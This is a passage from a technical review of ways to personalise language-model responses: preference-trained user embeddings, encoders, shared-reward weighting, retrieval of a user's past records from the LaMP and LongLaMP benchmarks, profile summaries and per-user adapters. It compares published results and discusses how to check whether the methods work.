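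For the three annotators who preferred short summaries, the trained model produced empty ones. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had extrapolated from pairs that favoured shorter text without setting a minimum length. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because someone who always picks the shorter text would like an empty one best. In a real service it would be a serious fault, because a user like Mara, who wants short answers, still wants an answer.

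In a second experiment, GPT-4 labelled pairs of responses according to six written preferences, such as "concise" or "unfriendly", and Li and colleagues treated each preference as a user. P-DPO was not given the written preferences, but GPT-4 still favoured its responses 70% of the time over those of the starting model, which had the preference in its prompt. This is a good result for embeddings, but each "user" had supplied more than 8,000 comparisons, and GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the responses.

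They also trained on PRISM, the ratings from 1,500 people that Kirk and colleagues use. GPT-4o, acting as each user, compared P-DPO's responses with those from pooled fine-tuning. P-DPO won 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons, depending on the user model, but ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good methods could both score above 50%. When Kirk and colleagues tested P-DPO with the people themselves, its advantage over pooled fine-tuning was small.

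### Looking up a vector or computing one

The main design choice is where the user's vector comes from. P-DPO looks it up by user ID. A user has a vector only if their labelled pairs were in the training data, and their new conversations don't change it until the next training run. The alternative is an encoder, a network that reads a user's history and outputs a vector. It can serve anyone who has a history, including people who joined after training, and can update the vector whenever the history grows.

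The encoder's task is harder, however. Training fits a looked-up vector directly to Mara's choices, whatever her reasons for them. An encoder must learn from other people's data which features of a history predict which preferences, then apply this to Mara's history. It will produce a vector for her even if she is unlike anyone in the training data.

Some encoders learn from preference pairs, as in P-DPO. Others learn by imitation. The system reads a person's past texts, and training raises the probability of the text the person wrote next.

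### Encoders that learn by imitation

Persona-Plug and User-LLM can produce user embeddings without preference pairs. Persona-Plug compresses a user's whole history into one vector and projects it into the language model's input space, where it acts as a soft prompt. User-LLM, from Google, pretrains its encoder on sequences of user activity and feeds the encoder's output into the language model's attention layers.

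Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, add a comparison with other people. Suppose Mara has reviewed a film. A text encoder turns her review into a vector $h$, which reflects the film as well as Mara. The same encoder turns $m$ other people's reviews of that film into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_m$, and the difference-aware embedding is

$$d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(h - h_j)$$

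This is Mara's vector minus the average of the others. All the reviews are about the same film, so the subtraction should remove much of what comes from the film and leave more of what comes from her.

A sparse autoencoder then compresses both $h$ and $d$ to drop irrelevant detail. This network learns to rebuild its input from a code with few active entries. Another small network turns the codes into soft-prompt vectors. The language model stays fixed and receives these vectors along with the text of the past review.

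Qiu and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews using METEOR, which measures overlap with the user's actual review on a scale from 0 to 1. For books, the model scored 0.174 with no personalisation, 0.172 with $h$ alone, 0.184 with $d$ alone and 0.223 with both. Persona-Plug also scored 0.223. Adding the text of the past review to the prompt raised the score with both embeddings to 0.316.

The embeddings therefore complement each other, but the text helped more than either. It's hard to say how much the embeddings add to the text, because the study didn't test a version trained the same way with only the text. Plain retrieval scored 0.210, but it involved no training, so its lower score may partly come from not having learned what Amazon reviews generally look like.

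Imitation suits a tool that drafts reviews or emails in Mara's name. It is a weaker guide for an assistant that answers her questions.

### The variational version

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder on preference pairs. It reads a handful of a user's labelled pairs, $D_u$, and outputs a probability distribution over vectors. The system draws a vector $z$ from that distribution and gives it to a reward model, which scores responses for that user. Training maximises

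$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry term, with $z$ as an extra input. In the second part, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the user's distribution $q$ is from a standard normal distribution, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps all users' vectors in one region, so a new user's vector is likely to be close to vectors the reward model was trained on.

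The distribution also represents uncertainty. If Mara has labelled only one pair, it should be wide, and the system can look for the comparison that would narrow it most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

For language, Poddar and colleagues built two simulated users from existing scores, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest. They kept mainly the response pairs on which the two users disagreed. A pooled reward model based on GPT-2 was right 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing, while the variational model was right 74.8% of the time. With four simulated users, the pooled model was right 53.5% of the time and the variational model 61.5%. The encoder only had to distinguish two or four types of user, and the variational model was much less accurate with four.

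To get the encoder to work with larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues showed it each labelled pair four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's other labels.

A reward model used to train one policy for many users must also keep their rewards on a similar scale. Preference pairs don't determine this scale, so one user's rewards may run into the hundreds while another's stay below one, and the first user then dominates training. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

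### A user as weights over shared rewards

Two methods from 2025 drop the encoder and represent each user by a short list of weights over shared reward functions:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{u,b}\, R_b(x,y)$$

This resembles the trade-offs between brevity and helpfulness in the section on routing, but here training finds the $B$ reward functions that best fit the users' choices, without anyone choosing or naming them.

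In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) start from an existing reward model that represents each response to a prompt as 4,096 numbers. They keep this model fixed and learn one matrix that turns those numbers into $B$ rewards, along with the weights for each user. They choose $B$, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data. The loss averages over each user's labels first, so people who label a lot don't count for more.

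*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which has the same structure as LoRe. The one practical difference is that a user's weights can take any value in PReF, while in LoRe they can't be negative and must add up to 1. If one of the shared rewards measures length, PReF can give Mara a negative weight on it, whereas LoRe needs a second reward that favours brevity.

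P-DPO also mixes shared components, but the mix passes through the whole language model, so its effects are hard to predict. PReF applies a user's weights directly to the shared rewards. Once those rewards are fixed, PReF can find the weights by logistic regression, which has a single best solution, and a service can add users without retraining anything else. PReF also chooses its questions for a new user so that each answer reveals as much as possible about the weights.

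Learning the shared rewards and the weights together is harder. Doubling everyone's weights and halving every reward leaves all predictions the same, so the data can't distinguish between the two versions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training from a random start gave very variable results. They instead arrange the labels in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition then finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table, and training starts from those patterns, with a penalty on large weights. This start is only useful if several people have labelled the same pairs, because users who have rated only their own conversations have no labelled columns in common.

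The gains on real people's labels vary. On Reddit summaries, with 150 labels from each of 20 annotators, LoRe correctly predicted 66.2% of those annotators' other choices, and a pooled reward model predicted 63.2%. On PRISM, with about four labels per person, LoRe scored 71.0%, the pooled model 64.0% and the variational method 64.6%. Bose and colleagues ran the variational method with its original settings, so tuning might have improved its score.

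In Shenfeld and colleagues' human evaluation, people preferred PReF's responses to GPT-4o's default responses in 67% of comparisons. Some of that preference may be due to improvements that anyone would have liked, rather than to personalisation. Separating the two would require comparing PReF with a model tuned on pooled preferences.

A reward function only ranks responses, so a language model still has to write them. The simplest way to use the reward function is to generate several responses and send the user the one with the highest reward. PReF instead steers the language model while it writes, without changing the model's parameters. Bose and colleagues also derive a version of LoRe that uses DPO and needs no reward model. It trains $B$ language models instead of $B$ reward functions and applies the user's weights to their log-probabilities, so a large $B$ means running many models.

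| Method | Source of the user vector | Learns from | What the vector controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | Looked up by ID | Preference pairs | Language model, through a soft prompt |
| Variational | Encoder that reads labelled pairs | Preference pairs | Reward model |
| LoRe and PReF | Weights fitted to the user's labels | Preference pairs | Mix of shared rewards |
| Persona-Plug | Encoder that reads past texts | Texts the user wrote | Language model, through a soft prompt |
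| Difference-aware | Encoder that reads the user's and others' texts | Texts the user wrote | Language model, through a soft prompt beside retrieved text |

### When the model ignores the embedding

A model can train smoothly and still give every user the same answers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in the variational method and traced it to two likely causes. Real histories are noisy and hard to compress, so the encoder's vectors are unreliable and the reward model learns to ignore them. It can still predict many labels from the prompt and response alone. The penalty term reinforces this, because it is zero for a vector that carries no information about the user.

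To detect the problem, they reversed every label in a user's labelled pairs, creating an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. A working encoder should give the two users clearly different vectors. On a simple dataset about favourite pets, an encoder built on Llama-3.2-3B did so, and the average vector for the reversed user was close to the original with its signs flipped. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the two vectors became the same.

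Kim and Kim also tried the helpfulness and honesty data, where Poddar and colleagues had found a separate cluster for each of the two kinds of user. In Kim and Kim's runs, the users merged into a single cluster. The same method can evidently work or fail depending on the setup, so a developer has to test each trained model. Kim and Kim's remedy includes an extra loss that pushes the vectors for the original and reversed labels in opposite directions. They report that the remedy reduces the problem and improves predictions.

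Bose and colleagues noticed a related symptom. The variational method's vectors hardly changed as new users supplied more examples, and neither did its accuracy.

Swapping embeddings between users works as a test for any of these methods, while reversing labels only works for encoders that take labels as input. An evaluator can take preference pairs from Mara that were not in the training data and count how often the model scores her preferred response above the other one when it has her embedding. The evaluator then repeats the count with Idris's embedding, and with the generic one if there is one. If all the counts are about the same, either the model isn't using the embedding or the embedding contains nothing useful about her.

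Swapping embeddings is more informative when the two users disagree. If Mara and Noor want the same thing, exchanging their embeddings should change very little, even if the model works perfectly. In Li and colleagues' length experiment, giving a minority annotator the embedding of someone in the majority should push accuracy far below 50%. A service with real users can average over many random swaps, which is analogous to assigning variants at random.

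We need the held-out choices to tell whether the model writes what each user wants, because its responses to Mara and Idris may differ without suiting either of them. If Mara's own embedding works better for her than Idris's but no better than the generic one, the model does use embeddings, and Mara may just have typical tastes.

### When the embedding captures topic

Encoders that compute user embeddings can pick up topic instead of style, just as similarity search can. Training the encoder to imitate a user's writing encourages this, because knowing that someone reviews thrillers makes the words of their next review easier to predict. The risk is also high when the encoder sees only prompts. Spohn and colleagues tested a soft prompt computed from prompts alone, and it failed on style preferences.

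The swap check can miss this fault. If Mara usually asks about spreadsheets and Idris about cooking, swapping their embeddings will change the answers, and each person's own embedding may well do better on their usual subject.

A more direct check is to divide each user's history by topic and compute a vector from each part. Mara's spreadsheet vector should be closer to her cooking vector than to other people's spreadsheet vectors. If the nearest vector usually belongs to someone else with the same topic, the encoder has mostly learned topics. A developer can also give the encoder only Mara's cooking history and test the resulting vector on her choices about spreadsheets.

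One possible remedy is to subtract other people's reviews of the same item, as Qiu and colleagues do. Training on preference pairs should also help. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the model can't predict from the topic alone which one the user preferred.

### When the pairs are badly chosen

Many services have texts that users wrote but no labelled preference pairs, so developers make the pairs. They can simply treat the user's real text as preferred and a sample from the model as rejected. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, found that DPO on such pairs often made the model worse. They personalised with retrieved history rather than embeddings, but P-DPO would learn from the same kind of pairs.

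Their alternative, GAP-DPO, samples ten responses from the model and measures the quality $q$ of each by its word overlap with what the user really wrote. It then chooses the preferred response $y_a$ and the rejected response $y_b$ that maximise

$$\sigma(-\hat z_{ab})\,\big(q(y_a) - q(y_b)\big)$$

where $\hat z_{ab}$ estimates how strongly the model already favours $y_a$. The rule therefore looks for a large difference in quality that the model hasn't yet learned.

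Jin and colleagues derive it by estimating how much one DPO step on a pair would raise the expected quality of the model's responses. Each response has a gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would move to make it more probable. If these gradients are nearly at right angles and about equally long, the gain is roughly proportional to the difference in quality between the two responses. The factor $\sigma(-\hat z_{ab})$ is the weight DPO already gives each pair.

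The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between a response and the user's real text. All three models start from the same base, and both DPO versions continue from the supervised model.

| Task | Supervised training only | DPO, real text against a model sample | GAP-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.367 | 0.249 | 0.448 |
| Product reviews | 0.441 | 0.327 | 0.499 |
| News headlines | 0.224 | 0.164 | 0.264 |
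| Book reviews | 0.308 | 0.332 | 0.386 |

Ordinary DPO made the model worse on three of the four tasks, while GAP-DPO improved it on all four. The comparison favours GAP-DPO, however, because it chose its pairs by ROUGE, the measure reported in the table, and so trained towards it. Most of the benefit came from the difference in quality, as the score for abstracts was still 0.448 without the factor $\sigma(-\hat z_{ab})$.

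Jin and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between the direction of the DPO updates and what the user values. Another, simpler reason may be that text Mara wrote differs from a model's sample in many ways unrelated to her, so the model can reduce the loss by learning to distinguish human writing from its own. This fits another of their results, in which ordinary DPO on book reviews scored 0.360 when the rejected text was another person's real review, compared with 0.332 when it was a model's sample.

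One check is to compare the model before and after DPO on texts or choices it hasn't seen. If it got worse, the pairs are the first thing to examine. Another check, which can be done before training, is to score the responses in Mara's pairs against Idris's taste, using his own texts on the same subject if he has any. If the response preferred for Mara nearly always scores higher for Idris too, the pairs mainly reflect general quality, and an embedding trained on them will capture little about Mara.

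## Retrieving a user's history into the prompt

Retrieval can start personalising answers with an unmodified language model and a single stored record, whereas routing and user embeddings both need training first. Most of the design work goes into choosing which records to include in the prompt, because adding more can make the answer worse.

### From request to prompt

The service stores each record as text, usually with its date. When Mara asks a question, the service turns it into a search query, ranks her records against that query, takes the top *k*, adds them to the prompt and has the model answer. In symbols,

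$$\hat y = M\big(\phi_p(x,\; R(\phi_q(x);\, P_u, k))\big)$$

where $x$ is the request, $\phi_q$ turns it into a query, $R$ returns the $k$ highest-ranked records from the user's history $P_u$, $\phi_p$ builds the prompt, and $M$ is the language model that writes the answer $\hat y$.

In *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, Alireza Salemi and two colleagues removed the standard instructions from each request and searched with the rest, so that words like "generate a headline for the following article" wouldn't affect every search. In a conversation, the query may also need to include earlier messages, since "now do the same for columns" is nearly useless without the message before it.

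The prompt template determines what the model can learn from a record. For headline writing, the template showed each record as an earlier article with its author's title, joined four of these, and put the new article last. The model could then treat the records as examples to follow.

### Ranking by words, meaning or date

BM25, a long-established search method, scores a record by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and greater length lowers the score somewhat. BM25 needs no training, but it can't match "relax" with "unwind". A text encoder such as Contriever can, because it compares vectors instead of words. Ranking by recency ignores the query and returns the latest records.

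BM25 and Contriever both mainly measure whether two texts are about the same thing, which may have little to do with what a user wants from an answer. Suppose Mara asks how to freeze the top row of a spreadsheet, and her history contains these three records:

| Earlier question | Answer she got | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| How do I freeze the first column of a spreadsheet? | Twelve detailed steps | 3 out of 10 |
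| How do I sort columns? | Three lines | 9 out of 10 |
| How do I descale a kettle? | Two lines | 9 out of 10 |

BM25 and Contriever would both rank the first record highest. If the template includes only the question and the answer, the model's example will be the twelve detailed steps that Mara disliked, and it will probably write something similar. The kettle record would be a better guide, although it has nothing to do with spreadsheets. The service could fix this by searching only highly rated records, or by including the rating in the template to show which answers to avoid.

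Topical similarity is the right measure when the answer depends on a fact. If Mara had asked which row of her budget holds the totals, the service would need the record about that budget.

### LaMP and LongLaMP

Most published tests of retrieval for personalisation use LaMP, a benchmark with seven tasks. Each test item contains a request, the user's records, and the text or label the user produced.

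| LaMP task | What the model must produce | Main measure | Average records per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which of two papers an author cited | Accuracy | 84 |
| Film tags | The tag a user gave a film, from 15 | Accuracy | 87 |
| Product ratings | The stars a user gave with a review | Average error | 185 |
| News headlines | An author's headline for an article | ROUGE-1 | 205 |
| Paper titles | A researcher's title for an abstract | ROUGE-1 | 88 |
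| Email subjects | A sender's subject line | ROUGE-1 | 56 |
| Tweets | A plain sentence reworded as the user's tweet | ROUGE-1 | 16 |

Many studies leave out the email task because its data are private. Scores from different years may also not be comparable, because the second task was categorising news articles in 2023 and later became tagging films.

In *LongLaMP*, Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) added four tasks with longer outputs: completing an email, writing a paper's abstract from its title and keywords, writing a product review from a rating and a short summary, and writing a Reddit post from its summary. They scored the results with METEOR, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the output and the reference text, with gaps allowed.

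Both benchmarks divide their data in two ways. The split by user puts different people in the training and test sets, so it tests whether a trained component works for people it wasn't trained on. The split by time uses the same people in both, with their earlier texts as records and a later one as the test, so it can also test methods that train something for each person. The Reddit posts have no dates, so Kumar and colleagues divided them at random instead. They describe the split by user as a test of cold start, where a system knows nothing about the person it serves. But their test users had between 34 and 120 records on average, depending on the task, so the results don't show how well retrieval works for new users.

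Retrieval helped with some LongLaMP tasks much more than others. With Llama 2 and the split by user, it raised ROUGE-1 from 0.177 to 0.349 for emails, but only from 0.277 to 0.287 for product reviews. People reuse greetings, signatures and whole sentences in emails, so some of the email gain may come from copying.

All these scores measure how well a model imitates the user, but only partly. In one tweet test, the original said that two friends had at least attended their maths lessons, while a model's paraphrase said that they had missed them. The paraphrase would still gain ROUGE-1 points for shared words such as "exam", "unlike" and "today". As with encoders that learn by imitation, a good score is better evidence that a model can draft Mara's emails than that it can answer her questions well.

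### How the ranking rules compare

Salemi's 2024 study tested several ways of choosing four records from a user's history to put in the prompt of FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, using the time-based split of LaMP. Lower scores are better for product ratings, and higher scores for everything else. The methods in the last three columns use trained components, which the next paragraphs explain.

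| Task | No records | BM25 | Recency | Contriever | Trained by reward | Trained by distillation | Best retriever per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.672 |
| Film tags | 0.359 | 0.387 | 0.377 | 0.396 | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.430 |
| Product ratings | 0.308 | 0.298 | 0.296 | 0.299 | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.264 |
| News headlines | 0.176 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.187 | 0.203 |
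| Paper titles | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.475 | 0.483 | 0.475 | 0.477 | 0.480 |
| Email subjects | 0.335 | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.401 | 0.394 | 0.415 | 0.433 |
| Tweets | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.444 | 0.440 | 0.448 | 0.441 | 0.461 |

None of the three untrained rules was best everywhere, and on tweets all three did worse than using no records at all.

The trained retrievers in the table both start from Contriever and learn from the quality of the final output. For each training request, the language model writes an answer with one candidate record in the prompt, and the system scores the answer against what the user really wrote. Training by reward makes a record more likely if its answer scores higher than the one from untrained Contriever's first choice. Training by distillation instead turns the scores of up to 16 candidates into target probabilities,

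$$p(d \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{score}(d))}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\mathrm{score}(d'))}$$

and trains the retriever to match them.

Results were mixed compared with Contriever. Distillation raised accuracy on citations from 0.636 to 0.668 but made no difference on film tags, and both distillation and reward training lowered the score for paper titles. The formula for the distillation targets may be part of the reason. If the only two candidate records lead to headlines with ROUGE-1 scores of 0.30 and 0.20, their targets are 52.5% and 47.5%, so the retriever hardly learns to tell them apart. If one record leads to the right label and the other to the wrong one, the targets are 73% and 27%. This fits the finding that distillation did better than reward training on citations and film tags, where an answer is either right or wrong.

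Choosing a retriever for each request worked better than training a single one. The last column shows results for a system that writes six answers, one with each of the five retrievers and one with no records, then uses a trained selector to pick one. It beat using no records on every task. A version that needs less compute picks one of the six prompts first and writes only one answer, but it gained less on most tasks (0.405 on film tags, for example).

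Recency did best in one comparison on longer texts. Qiu and colleagues tested four rules for choosing past Amazon reviews, using a 32-billion-parameter model, and measured METEOR:

| Rule | Books | Films and TV | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.257 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| BM25 | 0.265 | 0.212 | 0.215 |
| Contriever | 0.261 | 0.213 | 0.216 |
| Recency | 0.274 | 0.214 | 0.218 |

Outside books, the margins were tiny, and BM25 was about as good as picking at random. Any of a person's reviews probably shows how they write reviews, and the latest ones how they write them now. It makes sense to include random selection in any test of a retriever. If random selection does about as well as the retriever, the model is benefiting from having some of the user's records, and a better ranking rule won't add much.

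### Choosing records as a set

Ranking each record separately can produce a poor combination. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization*, give the example of someone who wants relaxing films for a Friday night. One record shows that the person likes comedies to unwind, and another shows that they like lighthearted films to watch with young children. Either record would help by itself, but together they may steer the model towards children's films.

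Their method, PURPLE, takes the 20 records that Contriever ranks highest and selects five. A small network reads the request and all 20 records together, so the score $f$ that it gives to one record can depend on the others. During training, the scores set the probability of drawing an ordered selection $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

$$P(p_1,\dots,p_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{f(p_k)}{S - \sum_{j<k} f(p_j)}$$

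where $S$ is the sum of all the scores. With three records that score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of drawing the first and then the second is 0.6 × 0.3/0.4, or 45%.

For each training request, PURPLE draws 32 selections of records. It rewards each selection by the log-probability that the language model, given those records, assigns to the text the user wrote. Training makes selections that score above the average of the 32 more likely. This reward is finer than accuracy or ROUGE, since two selections can lead to the same answer while one of them gives that answer a much higher probability. When Yuan and colleagues used each task's own measure as the reward instead, results were worse on all six LaMP tasks they tried. In live use, PURPLE takes the five highest-scoring records.

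With the smallest model Yuan and colleagues tested (3.8 billion parameters), PURPLE raised accuracy on film tags to 38.6%, from 36.0% with Contriever. Reading the records together seems to matter for some tasks. Without it, accuracy on citations fell from 66.2% to 61.3%, although tweet scores hardly changed. People who had seen some of the author's history also compared 250 pairs of tweets, and preferred PURPLE's version to a competing method's 57.2% of the time.

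PURPLE's lead over its competitors varied by task and model size, so the paper's description of it as consistently better is too strong. On film tags, PURPLE beat Contriever by 2.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.4 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. On LongLaMP with the 8-billion-parameter model, it had no clear lead, and for product reviews it scored slightly below BM25. A larger language model made much more difference than better selection. With plain BM25, accuracy on citations rose from 56.9% to 71.3% when Yuan and colleagues moved from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter model.

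### Choosing how many records

PURPLE always selects five records, regardless of how many the request needs. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how increasing the number of records affects the output. They combined the scores from six LaMP tasks into one quality index, and also counted how often the output was worse with records than without them.

| Records from Contriever | Quality index | Added tokens | Worse than with no records |
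|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 97.6 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.5 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.7 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.9 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

Average quality is highest with five records in the prompt, but nearly a quarter of those outputs are worse than with no records, so no single number of records suits every request.

Their method, ENOUGH, looks for a minimal sufficient profile, the shortest selection that gets nearly all the available benefit. It starts with no records and repeatedly chooses between adding one and stopping. The value of a selection $S$ is

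$$J(S) = g(S) + \beta\, p(S) - \lambda\, c(S)$$

The first term, $g$, is how much the records raise the log-probability of the user's real text compared with no records. The second, $p$, is how much more the user's own records help than similar records from other people. The third, $c$, is the number of tokens added, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ weight the last two terms.

Computing these values requires the user's real text, which a live service doesn't have. ENOUGH therefore searches in advance on training data, trying many sequences of records and computing the best value each choice can lead to. A small network learns to predict those values. In live use, ENOUGH keeps adding the record with the highest predicted value until stopping is predicted to be at least as good. The language model then writes its answer.

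Looking ahead in this way matters because the first record may be useful only when combined with a second. When Liu and colleagues trained the network on immediate gains alone, quality fell and the selections got longer.

ENOUGH beat eight other methods, including PURPLE, on all 12 measures with each of two language models. With Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 53.9% on film tags against PURPLE's 52.1%, and 19.9 against 19.4 on headlines (ROUGE-1 multiplied by 100). These gains in quality are modest, but ENOUGH also selected less text, averaging 510 tokens against PURPLE's 905. Without a penalty for tokens, its average selection grew from 512 to 741 tokens, but quality hardly changed.

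The second term in the formula corrects for a problem that is mostly left unaddressed in other retrieval studies. A record can help just by showing the model what a good headline looks like, whoever wrote it. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced users' records with other people's. The users' own records raised the log-probability of their real text by 0.041 per token, compared with 0.024 for other people's records on similar subjects and 0.012 for random ones. Some of the apparent personalisation in retrieval studies is therefore just the benefit of a relevant example. Developers can run the same test on any retrieval system.

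Both methods learn from texts that users wrote. An assistant that answers questions has no such texts to use as targets, though a developer could try using highly rated answers instead.

### Summarising the history

The main alternative to raw records is a profile summary, which a language model writes in advance and the service adds to every prompt. Kirk and colleagues say commercial assistants add notes about users to the system prompt, and these notes are much like profile summaries. A summary can draw on far more of the history than would fit in a prompt, and writing it beforehand doesn't delay the answer.

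Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, combined summaries of a user's history with retrieved records on LaMP. They wrote a different summary prompt for each task, requesting the researcher's interests and topics for citations, and a template of the person's style, including punctuation and capitalisation, for tweets. A small model, fine-tuned for each task, then received the summary and one record chosen by BM25. Without a summary, the model's 512-token limit left room for four records.

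| Task | Four records | Summary only | Summary and one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 0.709 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.188 | 0.170 | 0.181 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.448 |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.512 |

GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries in this table. They helped most with citations, where a list of research interests is nearly all the model needs. They did worse on headlines, probably because a description of someone's headlines leaves out wording that real examples contain. Richardson and colleagues point out that their method retrieves 75% less user data. This figure counts only the records in the prompt, and the summary may draw on dozens more.

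Qiu and colleagues got a similarly mixed result on Amazon reviews when they added a summary to the raw records. With a 7-billion-parameter model, METEOR rose in all three product categories, for example from 0.210 to 0.238 for books. With a 32-billion-parameter model, METEOR rose in two categories and ROUGE-1 fell in all three. Larger models may be better at finding the pattern in the records without a summary.

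A summary can also work better if it describes how the user differs from other people. An earlier method called DPL has the language model compare a user's reviews with those of other representative users and write a profile that includes the differences. In the same tests with the 32-billion-parameter model, this raised METEOR for books from 0.283 with an ordinary summary to 0.300, and it also helped in the other two categories. A summary such as "writes clearly and gives reasons" could describe most reviewers, so it is less useful to the model than "gives fewer reasons than most people".

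A summary also goes out of date, and an error in it affects every answer until someone corrects it, whereas a badly chosen record affects only the answer it was retrieved for. Because a summary drops most details, a service that needs exact facts, such as a user's allergies, should keep the records searchable too.

### Retrieval compared with an adapter for each user

A service could instead use Mara's records to train a LoRA adapter just for her. Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested both approaches on LaMP's time-based split. They trained each FlanT5-XXL adapter for 50 passes over one person's records alone. For retrieval, they put four of the person's records in the unmodified model's prompt. They also gave the retrieved records to each person's adapted model.

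| Method | Average gain over no personalisation |
|---|---|
| Adapter for each user | 1.07% |
| Retrieval | 14.92% |
| Both | 15.98% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards retrieval. The retrieval scores come from the 2024 study's selector, which writes six answers and picks one. That selector learned from many users, while each adapter learned from only one. But averaging the paper's scores for plain BM25 in the same way gives a gain of about 8%, still far larger than the adapters' gain.

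Salemi and Zamani attribute the adapters' weak results mainly to a lack of data. The language model can already follow an example in its prompt, so retrieval can use a single good record. An adapter starts with no effect and has to learn the person's habits by adjusting many weights. An adapter trained on 16 tweets, the average in LaMP, has little evidence for distinguishing a lasting habit from the topics those tweets happened to cover.

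In five of the seven tasks, users with more records were more likely to benefit from an adapter. For retrieval, the overall relationship was reversed, perhaps because the right records are harder to find in a longer history. The analysis left out users whose scores didn't change and recorded only whether the other scores rose or fell, so we can't use it to work out how many records an adapter needs.

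The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Headline writers had 205 records on average, yet adapters raised ROUGE-1 only from 0.176 to 0.178. Email senders had only 56, but their score rose from 0.335 to 0.343. Salemi and Zamani suggest that the model had probably seen much of the public text in its original training, but not the private emails. The training task also didn't always match the test. For citations, the adapters learned to write abstracts from titles and then had to choose between two references, so it isn't surprising that accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

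Authorship was a problem too. Of 18 users whose scores had dropped on paper titles, 17 were not the main author of most papers in their records, so their adapters had been learning from other people's writing. Retrieval and summaries can go wrong in the same way, so it is worth checking who wrote the records before using any of these methods.

### The user's own records or other people's

All the retrieval systems compared above search the user's own history. Other systems, including CFRAG and Persona-DB, find people with similar histories and put those people's records in the prompt. Researchers tend to call both approaches retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), but results for one are weak evidence about the other.

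Searching Mara's own history fails if she has no records, or if her records don't show what she likes. Searching similar users' data can help in the second case, because people who ask similar questions may have rated their answers even if Mara hasn't. But the system still needs some data from Mara to find those people, and they have to share her preferences as well as her interests. The retrieval method in Spohn and colleagues' comparison searches similar users' data.

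Searching other users' histories also adds a privacy risk, because a detail from Idris's history could end up in Mara's answer. If the service searches only each user's own history, Mara's records appear only in her own prompts. Salemi and Zamani restricted both of their methods to the user's own records for this reason. A service that uses similar users' data can reduce the risk by putting only a general preference in the prompt, such as "prefers short answers", instead of the original text.

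## Checking whether users disagree enough to need personalisation

Routing, user embeddings and retrieval can only help if users want different answers to the same request. If nearly everyone prefers a short answer to a question about spreadsheets, the service should give everyone that answer. Before building anything, a developer can use a fairly small set of labels to estimate how much personalisation could help.

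### The largest possible gain

Suppose a service can give one of two responses, A or B, and $z_u$ is the probability that user $u$ prefers A. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, compare the best that a service can do with and without knowing who is asking:

$$V_{\text{same}} = \max(\bar z,\; 1-\bar z), \qquad V_{\text{pers}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \max(z_u,\; 1-z_u)$$

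Here $n$ is the number of users and $\bar z$ is the mean of their probabilities. $V_{\text{same}}$ is how often users get the response they prefer if everyone gets the same one, and $V_{\text{pers}}$ is how often they do if the service chooses separately for each user.

Suppose ten users each choose between a short answer and a long one. Six prefer the short answer with probability 0.9, and the other four prefer it with probability 0.1. Giving everyone the short answer would match their preference 58% of the time on average. Giving each user the answer they usually prefer would match it 90% of the time, a gain of 32 points. All of this gain goes to the four who usually prefer the long answer, because they would get the answer they prefer 90% of the time instead of 10%.

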